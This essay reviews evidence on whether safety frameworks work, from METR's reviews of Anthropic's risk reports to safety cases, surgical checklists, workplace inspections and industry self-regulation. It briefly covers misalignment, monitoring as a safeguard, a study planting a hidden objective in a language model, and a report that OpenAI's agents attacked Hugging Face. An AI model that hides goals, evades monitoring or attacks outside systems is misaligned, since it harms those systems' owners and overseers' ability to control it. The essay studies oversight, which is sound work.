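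Reviewers of real models have no known correct answers to compare a company's conclusions with, but they can check whether those conclusions follow from the company's evidence. Under its frontier safety framework, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models. In 2026, the independent evaluator METR published several reviews of this kind, which check these reports as one of the framework's outputs.

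Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the case that misalignment poses little risk into eight main claims. (A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.) The first is that the models are unlikely to conceal strong capabilities. Most of the others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned, and whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were.

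Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

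Anthropic's conclusion was probably right because its models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, but this reason for confidence will disappear as the models improve. The conclusion is also little evidence that the framework would detect a higher risk. Planting faults and checking whether they are found can test this, and Anthropic partly relies on experience of that kind. It claims that its experiments with deliberately adversarial training make undetected, pervasive misalignment somewhat unlikely in its real models. That inference works only if accidental faults are about as easy to find as deliberate ones.

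The review was relatively lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, Anthropic had removed some examples from the public version of the report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

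METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive non-public data beyond the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concerns the danger that AI will make AI research move faster than anyone can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low. But it found that Anthropic had understated how much its research was accelerating, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the framework's early warning threshold.

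In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster, so the public can't properly check these estimates. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, but readers still have to trust METR about what that material contains.

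The disagreement over the threshold is probably the most useful result for judging the framework. A commitment to act at a threshold works only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, and two well-informed organisations with access to much of the same evidence disagreed. Anthropic had also changed the wording of this threshold since its previous risk report, which makes its conclusions hard to compare over time.

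On November 10, five days after the review, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR may have influenced this decision, but the timing is weak evidence that it did. Anthropic attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than to what it had observed in current ones.

Earlier reviews are better evidence that Anthropic changes its documents around the time METR examines them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the February version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version that Anthropic sent on March 3. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey Anthropic used as evidence. METR then updated this review to cover changes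 it expected Anthropic to make.

A better-argued report is at most an intermediate outcome, and METR's reviews may come too late to change decisions about the models themselves. The two reviews of the August report covered models as of a particular date and came out 14 and 16 weeks after it.

### Testing an assumption behind biology thresholds

Researchers can also test a framework's assumptions without testing the framework itself. Many frontier safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers often judge this partly by how well the model answers biology questions, assuming that its knowledge would help an untrained person in a laboratory.

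*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested that assumption on 153 novices, who attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Each was randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

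So few people succeeded in either group that the trial was likely to detect an effect only if AI more than tripled the completion rate. A smaller benefit could still matter if millions of people have access to a model. The trial tested models from mid-2025. It is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but poor evidence about the much more capable models that developers are assessing now.

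Nobody in the trial followed a safety framework, so the result can't show whether such frameworks reduce harm. It does show that a developer can use a control group to directly measure how much a model helps a novice, instead of inferring it from a written test. If developers repeated the trial with each major generation of models, they could check whether their thresholds trigger stronger safeguards too early or too late.

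## What tests of safety frameworks in older industries found

The AI studies were small and short, perhaps only because the field is new. Hospitals, factories and power stations have used safety frameworks for much longer, and some keep good records of who gets hurt. Researchers in those fields have measured whether checklists prevent deaths in surgery and whether inspections prevent injuries at work. But they have done little to test safety cases, which AI developers are now borrowing.

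### Safety cases spread without evidence that they work

Britain began to require safety cases for nuclear plants after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Disasters in other industries, such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, led to the same requirement. Railways followed in 1994 and defence in 1996. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and found that none had adopted safety cases because of evidence that they worked. It simply seemed better to write down the reasons for believing that a system was safe than to leave them unstated.

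There is also little evidence from after safety cases were adopted. A review of Britain's rules on major chemical hazards, which require safety cases, found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. On the railways, serious accidents became steadily rarer after 1994, but that trend had begun earlier, and the government was privatising the railways at the same time. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped keep the improvement going. The accident record can't confirm this, because nobody knows how privatisation alone would have affected accidents.

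Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reached much the same conclusion five years later in *Safety Cases*. They found a great deal of research on how to write, draw, review and automate safety cases, but almost none on whether the method as a whole makes anything safer. This admission is credible because all three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method.

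The claims that people make for safety cases are also hard to test. Habli and colleagues list seven that Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill drew from the literature and from interviews for a NASA report in 2017, using the broader term "assurance cases":

1. Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better than earlier practices did.
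4. They organise information more effectively than conventional methods.
5. They meet the challenges of certifying modern systems.
6. They offer an efficient route to certification.
7. They are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

None of the seven claims mentions accidents. The first is very hard to disprove, because anyone can explain a failure by saying the method didn't suit that case. The last could be true of a document that protects a company in court but protects no one else. Graydon, a NASA researcher, later broke the claims down into narrower hypotheses that one form of argument gives a particular person more of some benefit than an alternative does. Habli and colleagues find these easier to test but complain that together they don't explain how safety cases work.

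Practitioners mostly like safety cases. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine developers, analysts, researchers and government assessors. Seven said that safety cases help people communicate about safety, and three said that writing one makes a team think more rigorously. One analyst said that while writing one, he noticed he had relied on an assumption without evidence. Noticing this could plausibly prevent an accident, but the study didn't check whether anyone had changed a design as a result. Only nine of the 45 people invited took part, and they may have been the more enthusiastic ones.

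### Confirmation bias and the loss of a Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her objections in a post to a system-safety mailing list in 2014. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe will almost always find supporting evidence. Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias, so a review may not help.

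The standard example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's original manufacturers had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry that produced the UK government's *Nimrod Review* (2009), said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He also said that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing it, and that very few of them knew it existed.

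The inquiry's account fits Leveson's objection well. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes a passage that blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, so a shortage of time or money is unlikely to explain the missed hazard.

What the accident shows about safety cases in general is less clear. The inquiry concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft, as Hawkins (2025) notes in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. That conclusion compares a bad safety case with a good one. To judge the effect of *requiring* safety cases, we would have to compare the bad one with what the air force would have done if none had been required. It might have done nothing, and the aircraft would still have burned. But Haddon-Cave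 believes that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by giving people a false sense of security. If so, the air force might have looked harder for hazards without a safety case.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risks instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but he offers no test of whether they make safety cases better at finding hazards.

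The strongest reply to Leveson came from Wilkinson, a former regulator who had helped develop the British and Australian rules for offshore oil and gas. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* accepts that confirmation bias is a problem but says these countries deal with it by having a capable regulator challenge every safety case. It also cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the claim that Britain's offshore rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. For some companies, writing the safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. However, the 2003 review was about *perceived* benefits and disadvantages, and finding more hazards is only an intermediate outcome.

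A capable regulator is also expensive. Leveson wrote in 2014 that Norway had about 100 people auditing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. If Wilkinson is right that safety cases work because the regulator challenges them, a government that requires safety cases without hiring people to challenge them may get the documents without the safety benefit.

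Supporters and critics of safety cases have both cited accident rates, but neither side's use of them is convincing. Leveson points out that civil aviation has an excellent safety record and relies on prescriptive rules instead of safety cases. But airlines differ from oil platforms in many other ways, and in the same mailing-list discussion she warned against attributing differences between countries' accident rates to their type of regulation. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source for a claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, but he concedes that major accidents are too rare for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases.

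Defenders have since tried to build the search for counter-evidence into the method. Hawkins proposes that authors stop after each step of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also recommends documenting this search, and sometimes writing a complete opposing case that the system is unsafe. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed practitioners about how they gain confidence in a case, and 12 of them (63%) had used counter-arguments. But Hawkins illustrates his method on a simplified insulin pump of his own choosing, which can't show whether the method would have caught the Nimrod's fuel leak.

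A small experiment could settle part of this dispute. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, replied to Leveson on the mailing list with several questions that seemed small enough to answer, including how far people can prime a reviewer to believe that a system is probably safe, and how this affects the review. A researcher could plant known flaws in several safety cases, tell a random half of the reviewers that the systems had excellent records, and count the flaws each group found. Adding a group that had to write an opposing case would test the defenders' remedy. Marks and colleagues used the same basic method when they planted a hidden objective in a language model.

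### NASA's check on confidence calculations

A safety case seldom proves its conclusion, so someone has to judge how much confidence to place in the argument. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate that confidence. An analyst scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into an overall confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of these techniques for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016).

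The evidence for most of the techniques was one worked example with a plausible answer. Only two had any other evidence. For one, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed after a presentation agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. For the other, 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's answers typically differed from a student's by 0.66 to 1.10 points, depending on the type of argument. When students judged the same argument twice, their two answers differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, so the technique matched a student's answer about as closely as the student's own second answer did. However, the researchers had used the same answers to calibrate the technique, and nobody knew whether the students were right.

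Graydon and Holloway tested the techniques by trying to make them fail. They first reproduced each published example to make sure they understood the method. Then they changed the inputs in ways that should have either an obvious effect or no effect. They kept the proposers' own rules and weights wherever possible, which made it hard for proposers to object that the technique had been misused.

One test expanded an example to a system with 21 hazards. The technique gives one score for how well the evidence supports the claim that all the hazards are under control, and another for how much remains uncertain.

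| Version of the example | Support for the safety claim | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly favourable evidence on all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.099 |
| Strongly unfavourable evidence on one hazard | 0.765 | 0.096 |
| The same unfavourable evidence, with 19 of the other hazards listed as one | 0.079 | 0.868 |

Strong evidence that one hazard was out of control should have alarmed any reviewer, but it barely changed the result because the good evidence on the other hazards outweighed it. Listing 19 hazards as one turned an acceptable safety case into an unacceptable one, even though the system and the evidence stayed the same.

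Other techniques failed in different ways. One gave 90% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was almost certain that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86% when the analyst had almost no confidence in the list. Another assessed the frequency of failures separately from their severity, so it could not distinguish a system whose worst failures were extremely rare from one whose worst failures were its most common, although the second was about a million times riskier.

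Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the 12 techniques. They could not test the other three because the proposers had published too little. Two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had an example that gave them no suitable starting point.

The study's examples were extreme, and a technique that fails on them might still be more accurate on average than an expert's unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept this but say the technique's proposers would have to show it with experiments or historical records. They also tested only the calculations, so their results don't apply to a safety case without a confidence score.

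The method is still very useful because it required no accidents, companies or waiting. Anyone who proposes a numerical safety score for AI could use it too. For example, they could alter a few scorecards to check whether a model can pass the Moral Check Index of Amin and colleagues by offsetting one terrible result with several good ones.

### Rival theories of how safety cases work

Habli and colleagues think it is wrong to test safety cases the way new drugs are often tested, by seeing whether the data rule out the null hypothesis of no effect. A safety case is bound to have some effect, since it takes money and engineers' time away from other safety work. Showing that the effect is not zero would therefore tell us little, because it could still be harmful, or smaller than the benefit of spending the money on something else.

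They want researchers to compare process theories, which set out the steps by which a safety case is supposed to affect safety. An optimistic theory might be that writing the argument exposes gaps, engineers then change the design, and fewer accidents follow. A pessimistic theory might be that the finished document reassures managers, while writing it takes time engineers would have spent looking for hazards. A long, impressive document is consistent with both theories, but they differ on what happens to the design. Researchers could check that in engineering records long before an accident occurred.

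A study can improve a theory without proving it right or wrong. Habli and colleagues give two hypothetical results. A study might find that safety cases change designs only when the people writing them expect a regulator to review them rigorously, which would support Wilkinson. Or it might find that engineers act on the gaps only if they respect the person who found them. Later studies could build on findings like these, whereas a single verdict that safety cases "work" would do little to help an industry with a different kind of regulator.

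Their worked example concerns aircraft software. It is a proposed design, which they have not carried out. A researcher would compare three ways of justifying confidence in the software:

- a safety case, with an explicit argument drawn as a diagram that links each claim to its evidence
- a hazard log, which is a detailed table showing that every risk is low or tolerable
- the standard certification documents for airborne software, under a standard called DO-178C

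Comparing safety cases with a hazard log and with certification documents is fairer than comparing them with nothing, because a company that dropped safety cases would presumably use one of these instead. The researcher would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether each approach improved engineers' understanding and control of the ways software failures contribute to hazards. The researcher would then use safety reports from five years of operation to count the safety events the software had caused.

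Habli and colleagues would also compare the wheel-braking software of an ordinary piloted aircraft with software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the taxiway. They predict that a clearer, more rigorous safety argument will make very little difference to the brakes, which engineers already understand well, but will reduce safety events in the unmanned aircraft. This is a good prediction because it could easily fail. If safety cases worked only by reassuring people, there would be no reason to expect fewer events on the unfamiliar system.

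Few companies would pay to do the same safety work in three ways on one aircraft, so the researcher would have to compare different projects, whose teams and software also differ. Detecting even a halving in the number of events would usually require about 70 events, and observing that many serious failures could take much longer than five years. Habli and colleagues expect the full study to be expensive and consider observational case studies more practical. A case study could follow the steps from argument to design change at one company, but it would give a poor estimate of how many accidents the safety case prevented.

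Safety cases for frontier AI have appeared mostly since 2024, so none can yet have gone through a five-year comparison of this kind. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which make a similar argument, and found weaknesses that the company had missed or played down. But it did not compare Anthropic with a developer that used another method. For now, researchers could test the earlier steps by checking whether a developer changed a model, safeguard or release date because of a gap found while writing the safety case.

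The theory behind the worked example suggests that a careful argument should help most with frontier AI, because both the systems and their dangers are new. Leveson's objections also apply most strongly here, because a regulator who has never seen a similar system will struggle to notice what the argument has left out.

### A checklist that saved lives in one study and not in another

Medical researchers have tested a much simpler framework, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, on a large scale. The checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist with 3,955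 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

These falls are far too large to be chance, but the study had no comparison hospitals, and staff may have taken extra care because they knew researchers were watching. The researchers also measured an intermediate outcome, the share of operations in which staff carried out all six basic safety steps on a set list. It rose from 34% to 57%, which makes it more believable that the checklist had some effect.

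A much larger test then became possible in Ontario because the government made hospitals report publicly on their use of a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with over 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

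The study was large enough to almost rule out an effect like the halving of the death rate that Haynes and colleagues had found. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. Ontario's hospitals may already have been safer and had less to gain. Staff may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, which is suspicious for a new procedure in a busy operating theatre, but the health records could not show how carefully staff used the checklist. The first study may also have overestimated the effect.

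A randomised trial in Norway gives some support to the more hopeful view. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. Because the specialties started at different times, a general improvement in the hospitals was less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the checklist. With only five specialties, however, one enthusiastic department could have strongly affected the results.

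Together, the three studies suggest that the checklist can prevent complications when hospitals introduce it well, but that requiring hospitals to report its use doesn't guarantee the same benefit. From the study by Haynes and colleagues alone, a government could reasonably have expected a compulsory checklist to halve surgical deaths.

### Inspections, certificates and industry promises

California's workplace safety regulator inspected some businesses in dangerous industries at random, which gave researchers an unusually good comparison group. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable effect on jobs, sales or business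 survival.

The three researchers later studied a federal programme that had also assigned some inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 9% over the next five years. Similar results from two independent programmes are good evidence that inspections prevent injuries. But both studies measured the effect of enforcing safety rules, not the effect of the rules themselves, which applied to inspected and uninspected workplaces alike.

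OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, is closer to the AI frameworks because an auditor can certify that a company meets it, as with ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found that safer American workplaces were more likely to seek certification. Even after allowing for this, the study estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth. This is encouraging for management standards, but the companies chose whether to seek certification, and some may have made other safety improvements in the same year.

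The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles the voluntary promises of AI companies even more closely. The industry's trade association created it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on pollution and safety, but for many years the programme had no outside audits and no explicit penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using the emissions that plants had to report to the government. They found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

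This doesn't necessarily mean the programme made members worse. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from joining, and they may have been slower to improve anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and still estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

However, the same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than two thirds. An explosion destroys a company's equipment and injures its staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Members may therefore have followed the parts of the programme that served their own interests. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary frameworks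 will do more to prevent embarrassing failures than harms that fall mainly on outsiders. A study that measured only one kind of harm could easily give the wrong impression of the whole framework.

### What frontier AI lacks

The table compares the conditions that made these tests possible with the position of frontier safety frameworks.

| Framework or measure | What researchers could compare | Who decided where and when it applied | Record of outcomes |
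|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist in Ontario | 101 hospitals | The hospitals, under government pressure | Deaths and complications in health records |
| Surgical checklist in Norway | Five specialties at two hospitals | The researchers, at random | Complications and deaths |
| Inspections in California | 818 workplaces | The regulator, at random | Injuries and their cost |
| OHSAS 18001 | Certified and uncertified workplaces | The companies | Injuries and illnesses |
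| Responsible Care | Members' and non-members' plants | The companies | Reported emissions and accidents |
| Frontier safety frameworks | About a dozen developers | Mostly the developers, and more recently legislators | No shared record of incidents |

The studies of OHSAS 18001 and Responsible Care managed without random assignment, but they needed many workplaces and several years of records to account for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Frontier AI has neither, so a framework's effects would be harder to measure if developers chose for themselves whether to adopt it.

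Every study needed good records, and most of these already existed. Starting in 1987, before Responsible Care began, American plants had to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could see how members had performed before joining. AI incidents have no equivalent record, so a study of a new safety law would lack this baseline.

The small number of frontier developers is harder to change, but the Norwegian trial was a useful experiment with only two hospitals because they introduced the checklist one specialty at a time. A single AI developer could likewise introduce a new review procedure one product team at a time, in random order.

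Other AI frameworks don't face this shortage of organisations to study. Thousands of employers, hospitals and lenders use AI, and many could adopt a management standard or a documentation template. Researchers already have as many organisations as the studies of factories and hospitals did, but they lack a record of the people the AI systems harmed.

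## Why researchers and companies seldom run the tests

It may be impossible to test whether frontier safety frameworks prevent catastrophes, but many smaller tests are feasible. McNamara and colleagues tested a code of ethics with a questionnaire, and Boyd tested a datasheet in short sessions with 23 engineers. Researchers could have tested hundreds of other templates and checklists in much the same way, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the lack of tests. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the creators of almost two thirds of the tools they reviewed reported no check of any kind. Difficulty is an even worse explanation there, because a hypothetical example would have counted as a check, and writing one takes perhaps an afternoon.

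The main alternative explanation is that hardly anyone gains by running a test. It has four premises:

1. Researchers can publish a new framework with much less work than a test of an existing one.
2. Reviewers accept a small user study as sufficient evidence, whatever the authors claim for the framework.
3. Companies hold the data that a good test needs, and they would lose more from a bad result than they would gain from a good one.
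4. A framework makes an organisation look responsible whether or not it works.

If these premises were all true, we would expect many frameworks, some usability studies and very few tests of whether the frameworks work, which is roughly what the reviews found. But we would expect much the same pattern if such tests were simply hard to run, because usability studies are also among the easiest to do. Each premise therefore needs its own evidence.

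### A proposal takes less work than a test

One researcher can write a framework in a few months. To test its effect, she needs organisations that will use it, others that won't, and enough time for any difference to show. Habli and colleagues think such studies of safety cases need the help of engineers, users and regulators, and access to their workplaces. Kim and colleagues expect a proper trial of their assurance framework to take years. A researcher on a three-year contract could publish several frameworks before such a trial ended.

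AI has made desk research even faster. Contaldi (2026), a physicist, had an AI agent analyse three decades of submissions to arXiv, a website where many scientists post papers before journals publish them. The agent produced a complete draft about 3.75 hours after his first question, and he thinks the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. He found that submissions had risen most in fields where people can do all their research at a desk. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions in mathematics were 27% above their earlier trend, compared with 9% in astrophysics.

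This is only indirect evidence about safety frameworks. The number of papers in arXiv's main AI category was slightly below its very steep trend in the same months, so AI tools had not obviously produced a surge of AI papers. AI tools can also reduce the work that some tests require, for example by analysing interview transcripts, but they can't shorten the year that a company may need to try out a new procedure.

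A classification by Roel Wieringa and colleagues (2006) offers a way to check how researchers divide their effort. They devised it for requirements engineering, the study of how to work out what software should do. Three of its six categories matter here:

- A solution proposal presents a new technique and argues for its relevance.
- Validation research studies the properties of a technique that nobody has yet put into practice, for example in a laboratory experiment.
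- Evaluation research studies techniques or problems in practice.

"Validation research" is therefore narrower than validation in general.

*How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024) provides the count closest in subject to AI safety. It classified 126 studies, some in more than one category. Of these, 74 (59%) proposed a solution and 25 (20%) were validation research. Among the 74 proposals, 20 included validation research and 22 included evaluation research, so at least 32 included neither.

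In 20 of the 25 validation studies, researchers tested a solution that they proposed in the same paper, so at most five studies tested somebody else's technique. This supports the first premise better than the overall shares do, because people who test only their own ideas have a stake in the result. It also suggests that researchers get little credit for testing other people's frameworks, although they may simply find their own more interesting.

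The share of papers counted as validation research depends heavily on the counting rule. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025) classified each paper only by its main purpose and found no validation research. Yet only three of the papers that proposed a solution lacked an empirical study, so the zero does not mean that nobody in the field tested anything.

A good test can make a researcher well known, which is the best objection to the premise that proposals do more for a career than tests. The first large study of the surgical checklist is far better known than most proposals for making surgery safer. McNamara and colleagues published their finding that a code of ethics had no detectable effect, so journals and conferences don't reject all disappointing results. Counts of papers can't settle the matter, because that would require comparing how much proposals and tests help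 a researcher's career per year of work.

### The usability trap

Reviewers could correct the imbalance by demanding better evidence, but Dan Olsen, a computer scientist who studied tools for building user interfaces, argued in 2007 that they often demand the wrong kind. Berman and colleagues describe his "usability trap", in which researchers believe they need a short experiment with a few users, however flawed, to get published, even though such experiments are a poor way to judge a complex tool.

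Suppose a team claims its checklist will stop companies from releasing discriminatory hiring software. A reviewer asks for a user study, so the team gives the checklist to 12 students, who find it clear. The reviewer is satisfied and the paper is published, although nobody has checked whether the checklist stops any such releases. Olsen recommends choosing the method to fit the claim. The team would have to show that companies with the checklist made different decisions, or claim only that people can understand it.

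Most of the evaluations that Berman and colleagues examined were about usability, which fits this account. Researchers could also have focused on usability because it makes sense to test it first. But that would not fully explain the pattern, because they have seldom gone back to test the effects of the frameworks that passed, even for datasheets, which date from 2018.

The trap may explain why researchers who run a study choose to test usability, but it probably doesn't explain why others run none. It assumes that reviewers insist on a user study, but most of the tools in the broader sample had no reported check. Many researchers evidently published their frameworks without even a weak study.

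Some researchers think reviewers should demand less evaluation. Berman and colleagues accept that a narrow focus on evaluation could suppress innovation, and they cite Saul Greenberg and Bill Buxton, who argue that an early sketch of a new idea doesn't need the same evaluation as a working prototype. This reasoning is a good defence of a paper that presents its idea as untested, but a bad one for a framework that organisations already use or that its creators recommend to them.

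A conference could measure how much reviewers reward testing whether a framework works. It could send them three versions of the same paper: one with no study, one with a usability study and one with a test of the framework's effect. If the usability study raised scores almost as much as the test of effect did, authors would have little reason to do the harder work of testing the effect.

### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

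In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section restricted review articles and position papers, which authors can write without new experiments. It now considers them only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Moderators previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. 404 Media quotes arXiv as explaining that it received hundreds of review articles a month and that language models had made them "relatively easy to churn out on demand".

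arXiv published no figures to support the rule, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, looked for some. They used a language model to sort papers into reviews and non-reviews, counting position papers as reviews, and ran software that detects AI-written text on the titles and abstracts. For computer science papers from 2025, one detector flagged 43.3% of the reviews and 23.3% of the rest. This supports arXiv's suspicion about reviews. But the other papers were so much more numerous that they included almost six times as many AI-written ones, so the rule leaves most of the problem alone.

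Elazar and Antoniak also expected the rule to affect some subjects much more than others. They classed 49.2% of papers in the Computers and Society category as reviews, compared with 2.4% in computer vision and 59.7% of papers that a scholarly database had labelled "safety research", a loose category. They warned that Computers and Society could lose half its papers, but that is an upper limit because authors can still post reviews that have passed peer review.

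No one appears to have measured the rule's effect. By Contaldi's figures, computer science submissions rose by 33% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 24% a year earlier, so the rule didn't stop the growth. Papers on computation and language were 21% below their trend, but only 9.4% of that category's papers were reviews, too few for the rule to explain the shortfall, and the category's growth had already slowed before the rule. A better test would compare Computers and Society with computer vision before and after October 2025.

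Even if the rule works as arXiv intended, it may do little to get safety frameworks tested. Moderators might treat a framework as a position paper, but they might just as easily accept it as research if it includes a template or a small study, so the rule could encourage authors to add a quick user study. The rule also relies on peer review, and reviewers have accepted many untested frameworks.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) raises a further objection to arXiv's peer review requirement. In its model of how AI summaries of the literature go wrong, a summary is most reliable when it draws on every preprint, because peer review can filter out careful papers that disagree with the AI. Requiring peer review brings that filter into arXiv's own collection. For safety frameworks, this would do the most harm if reviewers rejected good criticism of popular ones.

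A newer rule limits quantity instead. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Since October 1, each person can submit at most two new papers a month. This limit will hardly affect a researcher who needs several months to write a framework.

### Companies hold the data

Outside researchers need a company's help to run a serious test. Habli and colleagues list the obstacles to testing safety cases: few public examples, data that companies can't share, no controlled studies, no funding, and the time and labour required. They are unsure whether industry would pay for such studies.

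Some of these obstacles are matters of choice. Researchers have developed standard argument patterns for safety cases so that teams can reuse structures that worked elsewhere. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of organisations reusing each other's patterns, mainly because few people publish their experiences. A company can describe its experience with a pattern without running an experiment, and often without revealing secrets.

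A simple calculation shows why a company might prefer not to publish a test of its own framework. Publication pays only if

p × B > (1 − p) × L + c

where p is the chance of a good result, B is what the company gains from one, L is what it loses from a bad one, and c is the cost of the test. Suppose that the company is 80% sure its framework works, but a bad result would cost it five times what a good one would bring. The expected gain is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so publishing the test doesn't pay even if the test is free. B is probably small for most companies because they already get credit for having a framework.

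The calculation is a weaker argument against private tests. A company that learns its framework is useless can stop paying for it and avoid most of L by keeping the result private, although a court might later force it to disclose the test. Companies also have good reason to prevent accidents that would hurt them directly. The third premise therefore explains the lack of *published* tests better than a lack of tests overall, and nobody outside the companies knows how many private tests exist.

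Outside evaluators have gained more access in 2026, but with limits that matter for this kind of test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In November, the company announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

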